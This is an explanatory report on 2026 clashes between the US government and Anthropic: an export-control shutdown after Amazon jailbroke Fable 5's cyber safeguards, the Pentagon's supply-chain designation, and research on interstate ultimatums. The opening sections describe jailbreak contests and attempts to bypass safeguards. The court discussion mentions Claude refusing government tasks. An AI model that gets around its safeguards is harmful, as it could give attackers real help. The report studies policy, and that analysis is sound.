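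Other tests went better for Anthropic. In a public contest, outsiders made about 100,000 attempts to break similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. They found two jailbreaks for individual tasks but no universal one. However, the contestants could not run highly automated attacks or rewind a conversation when the safeguards blocked them. A determined attacker might be able to do both, so the contest is weaker evidence about the safeguards than the institute's partial success.

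Anthropic and US officials disagreed about the jailbreak's severity largely because they measured different things. Anthropic compared what the jailbreak had produced with what an attacker could get from other models, and by that measure Amazon's finding added almost nothing. Officials seem to have focused on the capabilities behind the safeguards. One told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Fox Business reported that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

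If Amazon had shown that, the alarm would be easy to understand. But Moussouris's description and Anthropic's tests suggest that Amazon had only found a gap at the edge of the safeguards, so Anthropic's case looks stronger on this point. This doesn't settle whether Fable 5 was safe to sell. The British testers had made real progress in a few days, and a government could reasonably want to act before someone succeeded.

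Restricting one company also does little if others sell similar abilities. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market."

It is uncertain how much testing the government had done before it acted. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. But the 1 p.m. call came about a day after Jassy first raised the problem, so any tests of Amazon's finding before the ultimatum must have been quick.

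### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. Such a letter lets the Bureau of Industry and Security, Kessler's part of the Commerce Department, privately notify one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, with no public consultation. The bureau had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Kessler testified that other departments did not review the letter to Anthropic and did not need to.

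The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it. This included foreign employees in the United States, because the rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The restriction did not apply to American citizens or lawful permanent residents. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties for violations.

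He cited two sources of authority. One is a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other is a regulation about goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, examines both and finds no precedent for using them to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. Gizmodo reported that the letter did not mention cybersecurity, although that was the concern officials had raised. On June 18 a group of House members asked the department what evidence it had of a military intelligence risk and whether it had followed the consultation process the statute requires, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026).

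Even if the department can control the models, it is unclear whether letting someone use one counts as exporting it. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be controlling.

The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. But users never receive them, so a control limited to the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including researchers the company needed to repair the flaw.

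It is harder to say whether the rules cover a model's answers. They define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This could justify restricting dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use would also need evidence that the safeguards could not block those answers.

Whether access to the running model counts as an export is the most disputed point. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

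Commerce might respond that remote users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person could laboriously work out the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably should not make remote access to a model an export.

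Lawyers disagree about how a court would view the order. Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". On June 23, eleven days after Anthropic obeyed the order, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it. An order of doubtful legality can still take effect quickly, because a company that ignores it while waiting for a ruling risks prosecution.

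### Why everyone lost access

The letter would have let Americans keep using both models. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and left its other models running.

The outcome went much further than the order's wording and matched the 1 p.m. demand almost exactly. Lutnick's reply to Amodei suggests that officials intended this. Export law concerns foreigners, but here it also removed a product from the American market, because Anthropic could not comply in part at such short notice. With a few weeks to build a nationality check, the company might have kept its American customers, and the government would not have got the shutdown it wanted.

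The jailbreak does not easily explain why the order covered Mythos 5, because Anthropic had lifted that version's hacking safeguards for its vetted partners, which left them none to bypass. The earlier quarrel over which organisations were on the list may be a better explanation.

### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that weekend that the issue should be easy to resolve and that the next move was Anthropic's. But by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, while many security experts say there is no known way to build them. The earlier demand to take the models down was clear, and Anthropic could meet it in an evening, but the demand for safeguards had no obvious end point.

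The negotiations became more technical after that. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, went through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists. According to Fortune (2026), people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Amodei took a hands-off role, which reduced friction. Another source told Axios that he never stepped aside. Officials also told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed the government's security concerns, although the government would decide when it had done enough.

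Anthropic first tried to show that changes it had already made solved the problem. A US official told Axios that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body for AI, judged those changes inadequate. The company then made more changes, which the heads of the agencies gradually approved.

Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 first. On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Brown that certain trusted partners could use it again, citing "significant progress", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The permission covered organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. It did not cover Fable 5. Tech Policy Press noted that the letter explicitly dealt with deemed exports. Commerce thus relaxed the order without abandoning its disputed theory that access can be an export.

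To bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. This figure does not measure resistance to other techniques. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

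According to Anthropic, researchers at the government's testing centre tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is harder to see why a gap in the old ones justified an emergency order. But the official said the same centre rejected the first repairs, which suggests it was less satisfied than Anthropic claimed. Both accounts could be true if the centre thought the safeguards were strong overall but still wanted this gap closed.

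Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter dated June 30, which Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had made several commitments to the government:

- It will give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside them.
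- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, notify the government and share the new safeguards for testing.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard.

Anthropic presented these as a mixture of existing work and its own new proposals, and it had been cooperating with government testers for nearly two years. Still, the government ended up with more than it had asked for on June 12. Another developer could conclude that a shutdown is the start of negotiations. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

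### Why the letter worked and the deadline didn't

The 90-minute deadline passed without a shutdown. The letter arrived almost three hours later and led to a shutdown in less than five hours. It changed the company's calculation in ways that a phone call could not. But this is only one case, and the earlier call may have helped by giving Anthropic time to prepare.

Until 5:21 p.m., Anthropic had to guess whether and how officials would act. After that, it knew that leaving the models open to foreigners exposed it to criminal penalties, so both the chance and the severity of punishment in the earlier inequality had risen. The letter also made it easier to comply without conceding the argument, because Anthropic could tell customers that it was obeying a legal directive and, in the same statement, call the decision wrong.

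The original threat may have failed partly because Anthropic did not understand it. The penalty for leaving the models up was export controls. According to the official, Amodei realized only after reading the letter that these controls would force the models down anyway. If Anthropic had expected controls it could tolerate, it would have underestimated the consequences of refusing.

Even if Anthropic had understood the threat perfectly, the choice would have been less one-sided than it sounds. Both options meant a shutdown, and the main difference was who could end it. Anthropic could have ended a voluntary pause itself, but after the letter it needed the government's permission to switch the models back on. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. That assurance might have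 changed Anthropic's decision at 1 p.m. if officials had offered it then and Anthropic had believed it.

The episode hurt both Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic went almost 19 days without its flagship product, soon after filing to go public and raising money at a $965 billion valuation. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in the UK had lost access overnight. The European Commission said that such measures should not discriminate against partners, and French politicians urged Europeans to support their own AI companies. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* pointed to a presidential memorandum from the same month that told national security agencies to make sure no company could cut off an AI system they relied on, yet the government had made Anthropic do this to US allies.

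The effect on security is harder to judge. For those 19 days nobody could use the jailbreak, but if Anthropic's tests are right, attackers could have got the same help elsewhere. Defenders went without Mythos 5 for two weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that this had stunted allies' cyber capabilities. After the models returned, Moussouris complained that "trigger-happy guardrails" still hindered defenders.

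Officials learned that a letter to one company can remove a model from the market in an evening. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process. This should make the next threat more believable, though it also gives developers a reason to doubt that voluntary cooperation will protect them. A US official told Axios that Anthropic eventually understood that it had to be on the same side as the government.

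Anthropic also concluded that the two sides needed a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In July it published a draft scale from 0 to 4, based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. By Anthropic's account, many less capable models could find the flaws that Fable 5 found for Amazon, and every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, so the June jailbreak would probably score 0.

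Officials worried about the abilities behind the safeguards could object that this scale favors the company's position in the June dispute, although the draft lets reviewers raise a score, for example when a developer has no quick way to block the technique. If both sides had accepted a scale, an official making the 1 p.m. call could at least have told Anthropic how serious the government thought the flaw was, and why.

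## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's deadline in February 2026?

Four months before officials told Anthropic to take two models offline, the Pentagon gave the company a deadline to drop its last limits on how the armed forces could use Claude. This demand was very different from the later one because the Pentagon wanted to keep using the model.

The Pentagon's February 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic is the nearest real case to a demand to hand over a model. The Pentagon did not need the weights, because Claude Gov, a version for national security users, already ran on military systems. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in August, sets out the undisputed facts. Once Claude was installed, Anthropic could not see what the military asked it, alter the model or shut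 it down. The Pentagon was asking Anthropic to give up its remaining control, a usage policy made up of contract terms that the company had no technical means of enforcing.

### A dispute over two uses

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. Officials said Anthropic must first accept "all lawful uses" in place of its own restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of these restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include similar wording in every contract for AI services.

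In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each limit. On surveillance, he argued that the law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. His objection on weapons was mainly practical. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. He had offered joint research to improve them, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

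The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied wanting either use. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. Officials objected to a supplier having any say. In their view, Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and commanders decide what to do within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later said that in a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. A commander would understandably find that intolerable. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy itself.

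Both sides said the military should not do these two things, at least for now, but they still could not agree on a contract. The difference between them would matter in unclear cases, such as buying location data in bulk, which may be lawful but still count as mass surveillance to Anthropic. Fortune suggested that the dispute might be about how each side defined "surveillance" and "autonomous".

### The two threats

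Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday, February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He then gave the company until Friday to accept all lawful uses. The deadline was 5:01 p.m. according to press reports, and 5:00 according to an Anthropic executive's account in the court record.

Compliance required only a signature, so three days was enough. The short deadline in June left Anthropic no time to repair its model, but a longer deadline in February would not have added an option that either side wanted.

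One of Hegseth's threats was to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry to put national security needs first. Presidents normally use it to increase production, and ARY News' *US Defense Dept gives Anthropic Friday deadline to drop AI curbs* reports that it was last used during the Covid pandemic. The government would have used it to run Anthropic's software without the company's agreement, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). That would have been unprecedented and open to legal challenge.

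His other threat was to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Congress created one version in 2010 because it feared hostile actors would slip malicious code into military equipment. It added a broader version in 2018. According to Amodei, the government had never before applied the label to an American company. Hegseth said he would also keep Anthropic from working with other agencies or with anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, which went beyond what the 2010 law allows.

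### Do the threats contradict each other?

Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated Anthropic as a danger to it. Lin later used the same point against the government, reasoning that if Hegseth had feared sabotage, he would hardly have proposed forcing Anthropic to supply a product the military would rely on.

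The objection is logically weaker than it sounds. A factory that depends on a single supplier for a part may also worry that the supplier will withhold it, and the worry grows with the dependence. The factory could try to force the supplier to deliver, or it could switch to another one. If Hegseth meant the threats as alternatives, as the account in the court record describes them, they were two reasonable responses to the same problem.

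The two threats are hard to reconcile if Hegseth meant to carry out both at once, as a senior Pentagon official described in aggregoctt's *Pete Hegseth tells Anthropic to fall in line with DoD desires*. The military would then have been forcing a company to supply a product while telling its own contractors to get rid of it. The threats also conflict if the danger is sabotage, as the 2010 law requires, because nobody should want to force a saboteur to supply software. The government could consistently call Anthropic an awkward supplier of something valuable, but the 2010 law does not cover that.

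The combination was also poor bargaining. If the government had compelled Anthropic, the military would have used Claude without limits, just as it would have if Anthropic had agreed. By refusing, the company would at least have kept its public position and its right to sue.

Adding a threat can weaken an ultimatum by making a harsher threat less likely to be carried out, as some invented figures show. Suppose a developer would lose 100 if it were designated, and 60 if it gave up its limits or the government overrode them. If it is 70% sure that refusing will bring a designation, it expects to lose 70 by refusing and 60 by complying, so it complies. Officials then add the threat of compulsion, and the developer now thinks there is a 40% chance of designation and a 30% chance of compulsion. Its expected loss from refusing falls to 40 + 18 = 58, so it refuses, even though the chance that the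 government will act is still 70%.

### After the deadline

On Thursday, February 26, Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help. *Trump Orders Government to Stop Using Anthropic After Pentagon Standoff* (Barnes, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation 13 minutes after the deadline. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

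Agencies began cutting off Claude within hours. On March 4, Anthropic received formal notices under both supply-chain laws. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here," but the talks failed.

The government carried out only some of its threats. It designated Anthropic a supply chain risk but did not use the Defense Production Act. Its lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for the ban on all commercial activity, and they did not defend it. The president had promised never to do business with Anthropic again, but by April White House officials were discussing collaboration on the company's Mythos model, and the NSA had begun to deploy it, according to news reports cited by Lin. The Pentagon used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely”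 A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because a challenge under the 2018 law goes directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures in her case on March 26. On April 8 the appeals court declined to do the same, weighing what it called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in wartime military procurement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts also reached opposite conclusions in their final rulings.

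| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful, by 2 to 1 (September 25) |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Position in late November | A permanent injunction blocks it | In force for Pentagon work, with a request for rehearing pending |

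Lin and the appeals court disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently. Lin held that the 2010 law concerns covert sabotage, which has little to do with a supplier that states its terms openly. The 2018 law also covers a person who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority at the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit read this to include training a model to decline certain tasks, whatever the motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant.

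The courts also disagreed about the risk that Anthropic would tamper with Claude. Michael had warned in March that the company might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The government dropped that claim once Anthropic showed that it had no access to installed models, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to install it. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority in Washington, thought the worry reasonable because Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training. He wrote that a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He pointed to tasks that Claude had already refused for government users. One refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention,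 involved the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had since dealt with it.

The courts' conclusions about motive are harder to reconcile, since Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that they worked from the same facts and record. Lin had considerable evidence. Hegseth announced the designation before anyone had written the analysis to support it. Michael then wrote a four-page analysis on the next business day, while still negotiating the contract, although Pentagon rules assign that analysis to the under secretary for intelligence. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The ban on all commercial activity also makes little sense as a way to protect military software.

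The appeals court is more persuasive in holding that the Pentagon may keep a product out of its weapons if that product might decline to work. But the Pentagon could have kept Anthropic's product out by ending its contracts, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The Pentagon's lawyers replied that ordinary procurement powers would not deal well enough with Anthropic as a subcontractor, a concern Michael never raised in his memo.

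Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. In September it was poised to move all its classified AI work to other models by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On November 20 Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Anthropic describes its restrictions much more narrowly, saying it had kept only two limits.

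### Why did Anthropic refuse?

The contract gave the Pentagon little leverage because Amodei had already said that he would rather lose it than drop the two limits. Officials therefore turned to a heavier penalty. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars and wipe out between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers. These are a plaintiff's estimates, but more than a hundred business customers did contact the company in alarm.

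Anthropic weighed this against a loss that is hard to measure. It said that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had started the company. A company that attracts staff and customers through its reputation for safety might also lose some of both. By accepting "all lawful uses", Anthropic would also have agreed in advance to any use that Congress or government lawyers later decided was lawful.

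The Pentagon had its own reasons not to compromise. Hegseth had just required every AI supplier to accept the wording, and an exception for Anthropic would have encouraged the others to ask for one.

By late February both sides had argued their case in public for weeks. Amodei had published a long essay and given an interview to the *New York Times*, and the Pentagon had called him a liar with a "god complex". Publicity probably made the threat more believable, but it also made giving in harder, because after Thursday's statement everyone would have seen Amodei back down if he had signed on Friday.

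By Anthropic's account, it had conceded more than the Pentagon. The company had dropped all but two restrictions. The Pentagon sent what CBS News called its best and final offer on Wednesday night, but Anthropic said the new safeguards came with "legalese" that would let the military ignore them at will. Michael's email of March 4 suggests that a deal was still possible, but it doesn't show whether a later deadline would have produced one or whether the penalty had brought the two sides closer.

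Anthropic had some reason to doubt that the government would follow through. Compulsion was legally untested, and no American company had received the designation before. Officials also worried about losing Claude, according to an Axios report cited in Newser's *Sources*. If Anthropic expected a bluff, it was wrong about the designation. But Amodei wrote that the threats did not change his position, and he might well have refused even if he had been certain of the outcome.

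The assurance that complying would spare Anthropic was also weak. Trump imposed part of the penalty while the company still had more than an hour to comply. The government's lawyers later told Lin that the Pentagon feared secret changes to the model whatever its contract allowed, and she took this as a concession that accepting the terms on February 27 would not have spared the company. Her reading may be too strict, because what lawyers say months later to defend a decision is poor evidence of what Hegseth would have done if Anthropic had signed, and Michael was still trying to get a signed contract. A developer that reads the ruling before the next ultimatum could still reasonably wonder whether signing would protect it.

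### Was the penalty meant for other companies?

The ultimatum did not change Anthropic's terms, but it may have been more useful to the Pentagon as a warning. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and noted that public examples work by deterring others. The others here were presumably AI companies and defence contractors.

The behaviour of rival developers is weak evidence that the punishment worked. Hegseth had told Amodei that other vendors never raised these concerns, and before the deadline WRTV's *Hegseth reportedly gives Anthropic deadline to allow unrestricted AI military use* described Anthropic as the last of its peers not to supply the new military network. Companies that had already agreed cannot have done so because of a punishment that came later. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It said the deal included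 safeguards, which Amodei dismissed in a leaked memo as "safety theater". OpenAI may have moved faster out of fear, but it may also have wanted to take a competitor's business.

Contractors offer better evidence. Trade associations told Lin that their members had terminated contracts and feared similar treatment. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic lost business from that switch, although the associations were supporting its case and had reason to stress the damage.

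What followed might also encourage other developers. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. In November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing on record, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The listing is weaker evidence about the penalty's effect than it seems, because Lin had suspended most of the penalty after a month. A smaller developer might not survive that month, or be able to pay for two lawsuits.

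The ruling in Washington could deter more companies than the original announcement did. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. Nearly every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so if the ruling stands, the Pentagon could make the same threat to almost any of them and cite the court's decision.

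## How often do ultimatums between states succeed, and when do they end in war?

Anthropic met neither of the deadlines that the US government set it in 2026. Two cases are too few to show how often ultimatums work, but political scientists have counted the results of hundreds of threats between states since the First World War. The target gives way a little less than half the time in the broadest counts, and full-scale war is much rarer than refusal.

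### The main counts

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) is the largest collection, with 210 threats. In each, one state explicitly demanded that another make a material change to the existing situation and threatened military force if it refused. Sechser counted a threat as successful if the target voluntarily met the challenger's main demands, which happened in 41.4% of episodes.

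Few of these threats were full ultimatums, because leaders like to keep their options open and so rarely set an explicit deadline. Tim Sweijs of the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) compiled a narrower list of 87 full ultimatums, all backed by a threat of violence. HCSS's *The Use and Utility of Ultimata in Coercive Diplomacy*, which introduces his book, reports that the target complied in almost half the cases.

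The record of the United States looks much worse. Robert Art, who edited a 2003 book of case studies on American coercive diplomacy with Patrick Cronin, said at a United States Institute of Peace briefing that the country had achieved its objective only 20% of the time over the previous 12 years. According to Cebul and colleagues, the book's 15 prominent cases include no complete successes and more failures than qualified successes. The two descriptions are compatible if Art's 20% includes some of the qualified successes.

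*Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?* (Fey and Kenkel, 2019) examined 406 international crises, 62 of which involved an ultimatum. War broke out in 8 of those 62 crises (13%) and in 49 of the other 344 (14%). The difference is small enough to be chance, and the paper found no clear effect of ultimatums on war after allowing for other influences, such as the involvement of a major power. These figures do not show how often an ultimatum led to the war that followed it.

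| Study | What it counts | Period | Cases | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sechser | Explicit demands backed by a threat of force, with or without a deadline | 1918–2001 | 210 | 41.4% full compliance |
| Sweijs, reported by HCSS | Ultimatums backed by a threat of violence | 1920–2020 | 87 | Compliance in almost half |
| Art and Cronin, reported by USIP and Cebul and colleagues | Prominent cases of US coercive diplomacy | Mainly after the Cold War | 15 | 20% success, none of it complete |
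| Fey and Kenkel | Crises with an ultimatum | 1918–2007 | 62 | 13% ended in war |
| Fey and Kenkel | Crises without one | 1918–2007 | 344 | 14% ended in war |

If about half of all targets refuse an ultimatum and 13% of ultimatums end in war, only around a quarter of refusals lead to war. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different lists of cases.

But a target that refuses may still lose what the other side wanted. HCSS reports that in most cases where an ultimatum led to escalation, the coercer got what it had demanded. Iraq rejected the American demand to leave Kuwait in 1990, and a coalition army then drove it out. Sechser records this as a failed threat because the United States would have preferred to get the same result without fighting.

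### Why the rates differ

Art and Cronin studied prominent confrontations, such as those over Somalia and Kosovo. A confrontation usually becomes prominent because the target resisted. Sechser looked for threats of every kind, including little-remembered ones that brought immediate compliance. He points out that the standard lists of international crises can omit such threats because nobody came close to fighting.

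Other lists have exaggerated failure in a different way. Petersen's 1986 dataset counted every war between states as a failed threat, but states often attack without first making a demand, as Egypt and Syria did in their surprise attack on Israel in 1973.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. The Art and Cronin study classed American pressure on North Korea in 1994 as a failure, partly because North Korea later cheated on the resulting agreement. Robert Gallucci, who took part in the negotiations, disputed this at the USIP briefing. He said officials had expected some cheating and had wanted to stop the nuclear programme they could see, which the agreement may have delayed by up to 15 years.

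When there are few cases, disputes about individual ones can change the overall result. In *Cheap Threats*, Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argued that American threats worked 55% of the time during the Cold War (11 cases) and 25% of the time afterwards (8 cases). Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, challenged three of the Cold War successes. One was a supposed nuclear ultimatum to China in 1953, which the American secretary of state gave to India's prime minister, apparently hoping he would pass it on. The prime minister denied doing so. If those three cases are not counted as successes, the Cold War rate falls to 27%, close to the 25% for the later period.

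Two studies of deterrent threats found success rates of 59% and 50%, both higher than the 41.4% Sechser found for compellent threats. This fits Schelling's view that compellence is harder than deterrence, but Sechser regards the comparison as tentative because states may use the two kinds of threat in different circumstances.

### Threats that nobody makes

All of these rates are subject to a selection effect because they cover only the threats that governments chose to make, which are not a representative sample of the threats they could have made.

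In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes, 60 targets give way to an ordinary request without being threatened. In another 25, the demanding side expects a refusal and does not want a fight, so it drops the matter. It makes a threat in the remaining 15, and 6 targets comply. A researcher would record a success rate of 40%. If the demanding side had opened every dispute with a threat, and the threat had not made the 60 cooperative targets more stubborn, the rate would have been at least 66%. An official can't use either rate to predict what the next threat will achieve unless they know which of the three groups the new dispute belongs to.

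In Sechser's data, half of the threats accompanied by troop mobilisations or conspicuous manoeuvres succeeded, compared with 12.5% of those without. Mobilising may have made the threats more believable. But states may also mobilise mainly in disputes they care about, and the target might have given way in those disputes anyway. This makes it hard to tell whether a state should mobilise to make its threat more likely to succeed.

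Selection can also make costly signals look less effective than they are. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox* draws on more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue American presidents' compellent threats and mobilisations since 1970. It finds that very costly signals tend to come when compellence is already likely to fail. If a president sends an aircraft carrier to a hopeless dispute and the threat fails, the failure does not show that the carrier made things worse. The study's results also cast doubt on theories that stress reputation and assurances, so the case for assurances is less secure than the theory alone would suggest.

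Fey and Kenkel offer an explanation for why crises with and without ultimatums end in war about equally often. Suppose one country knows how strong it is and its opponent does not. If a long negotiation gave strong countries better terms, a weaker one could get them by bargaining as if it were strong. So every country that settles must get the same terms, whatever its strength, and any country strong enough to do better by fighting will fight. An ultimatum, as a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, produces the same result.

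A state that bargains well will therefore choose either an ultimatum or some other procedure that carries the same risk of war, so the cases on record would show no difference. The researchers add that this does not predict the effect of imposing an ultimatum on a dispute that the parties would have handled in another way. So their figures of 13% and 14% are poor evidence that adding an ultimatum to a negotiation is harmless.

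### Do strong states fail more often?

Sechser found that powerful states got their way less often than weaker ones. Challengers with bigger military budgets than their targets succeeded 36.2% of the time, compared with 59.6% for those with smaller budgets. When a nuclear-armed state threatened one without nuclear weapons, it succeeded in only 6 of 33 episodes.

In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) attributes this to the target's fear of losing its reputation for toughness if it gives in to a state that could easily make further demands. A challenger that understood this risk could demand less or offer something in return, but strong challengers tend to underestimate the loss of reputation and so compensate the target too little.

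Sechser's example in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* is the Soviet Union's treatment of Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base, several islands and a border further from Leningrad. He reduced these demands only a little over months of talks, and believed the Finns would not dare to resist. They did, and the war that began that November killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Finland ended up giving away more territory than Stalin had originally asked for.

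Sechser's bargaining model also suggests that military power encourages states to make riskier demands. A hypothetical example shows one way this could happen. Two states dispute territory worth 100 to each, and the demanding state has a 70% chance of winning a war over it. If the target fights, it can expect to keep 30 minus its cost of war, so it will accept any demand up to 70 plus that cost. The demanding state knows only that the target's cost is between 0 and 40, with every value equally likely.

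If c is what war would cost the demanding state, the demand that gives it the highest average gain is

70 + (40 − c) / 2

and the chance of refusal is (40 − c) / 80. A state that would lose 20 by fighting should demand 80 and accept a 25% risk of refusal. A stronger state that would lose only 4 should demand 88, with a 45% risk. The stronger state fails more often, yet it is bargaining sensibly. By similar reasoning, Sechser expects threats to succeed more often against targets that seem very determined, because coercers ask less of them.

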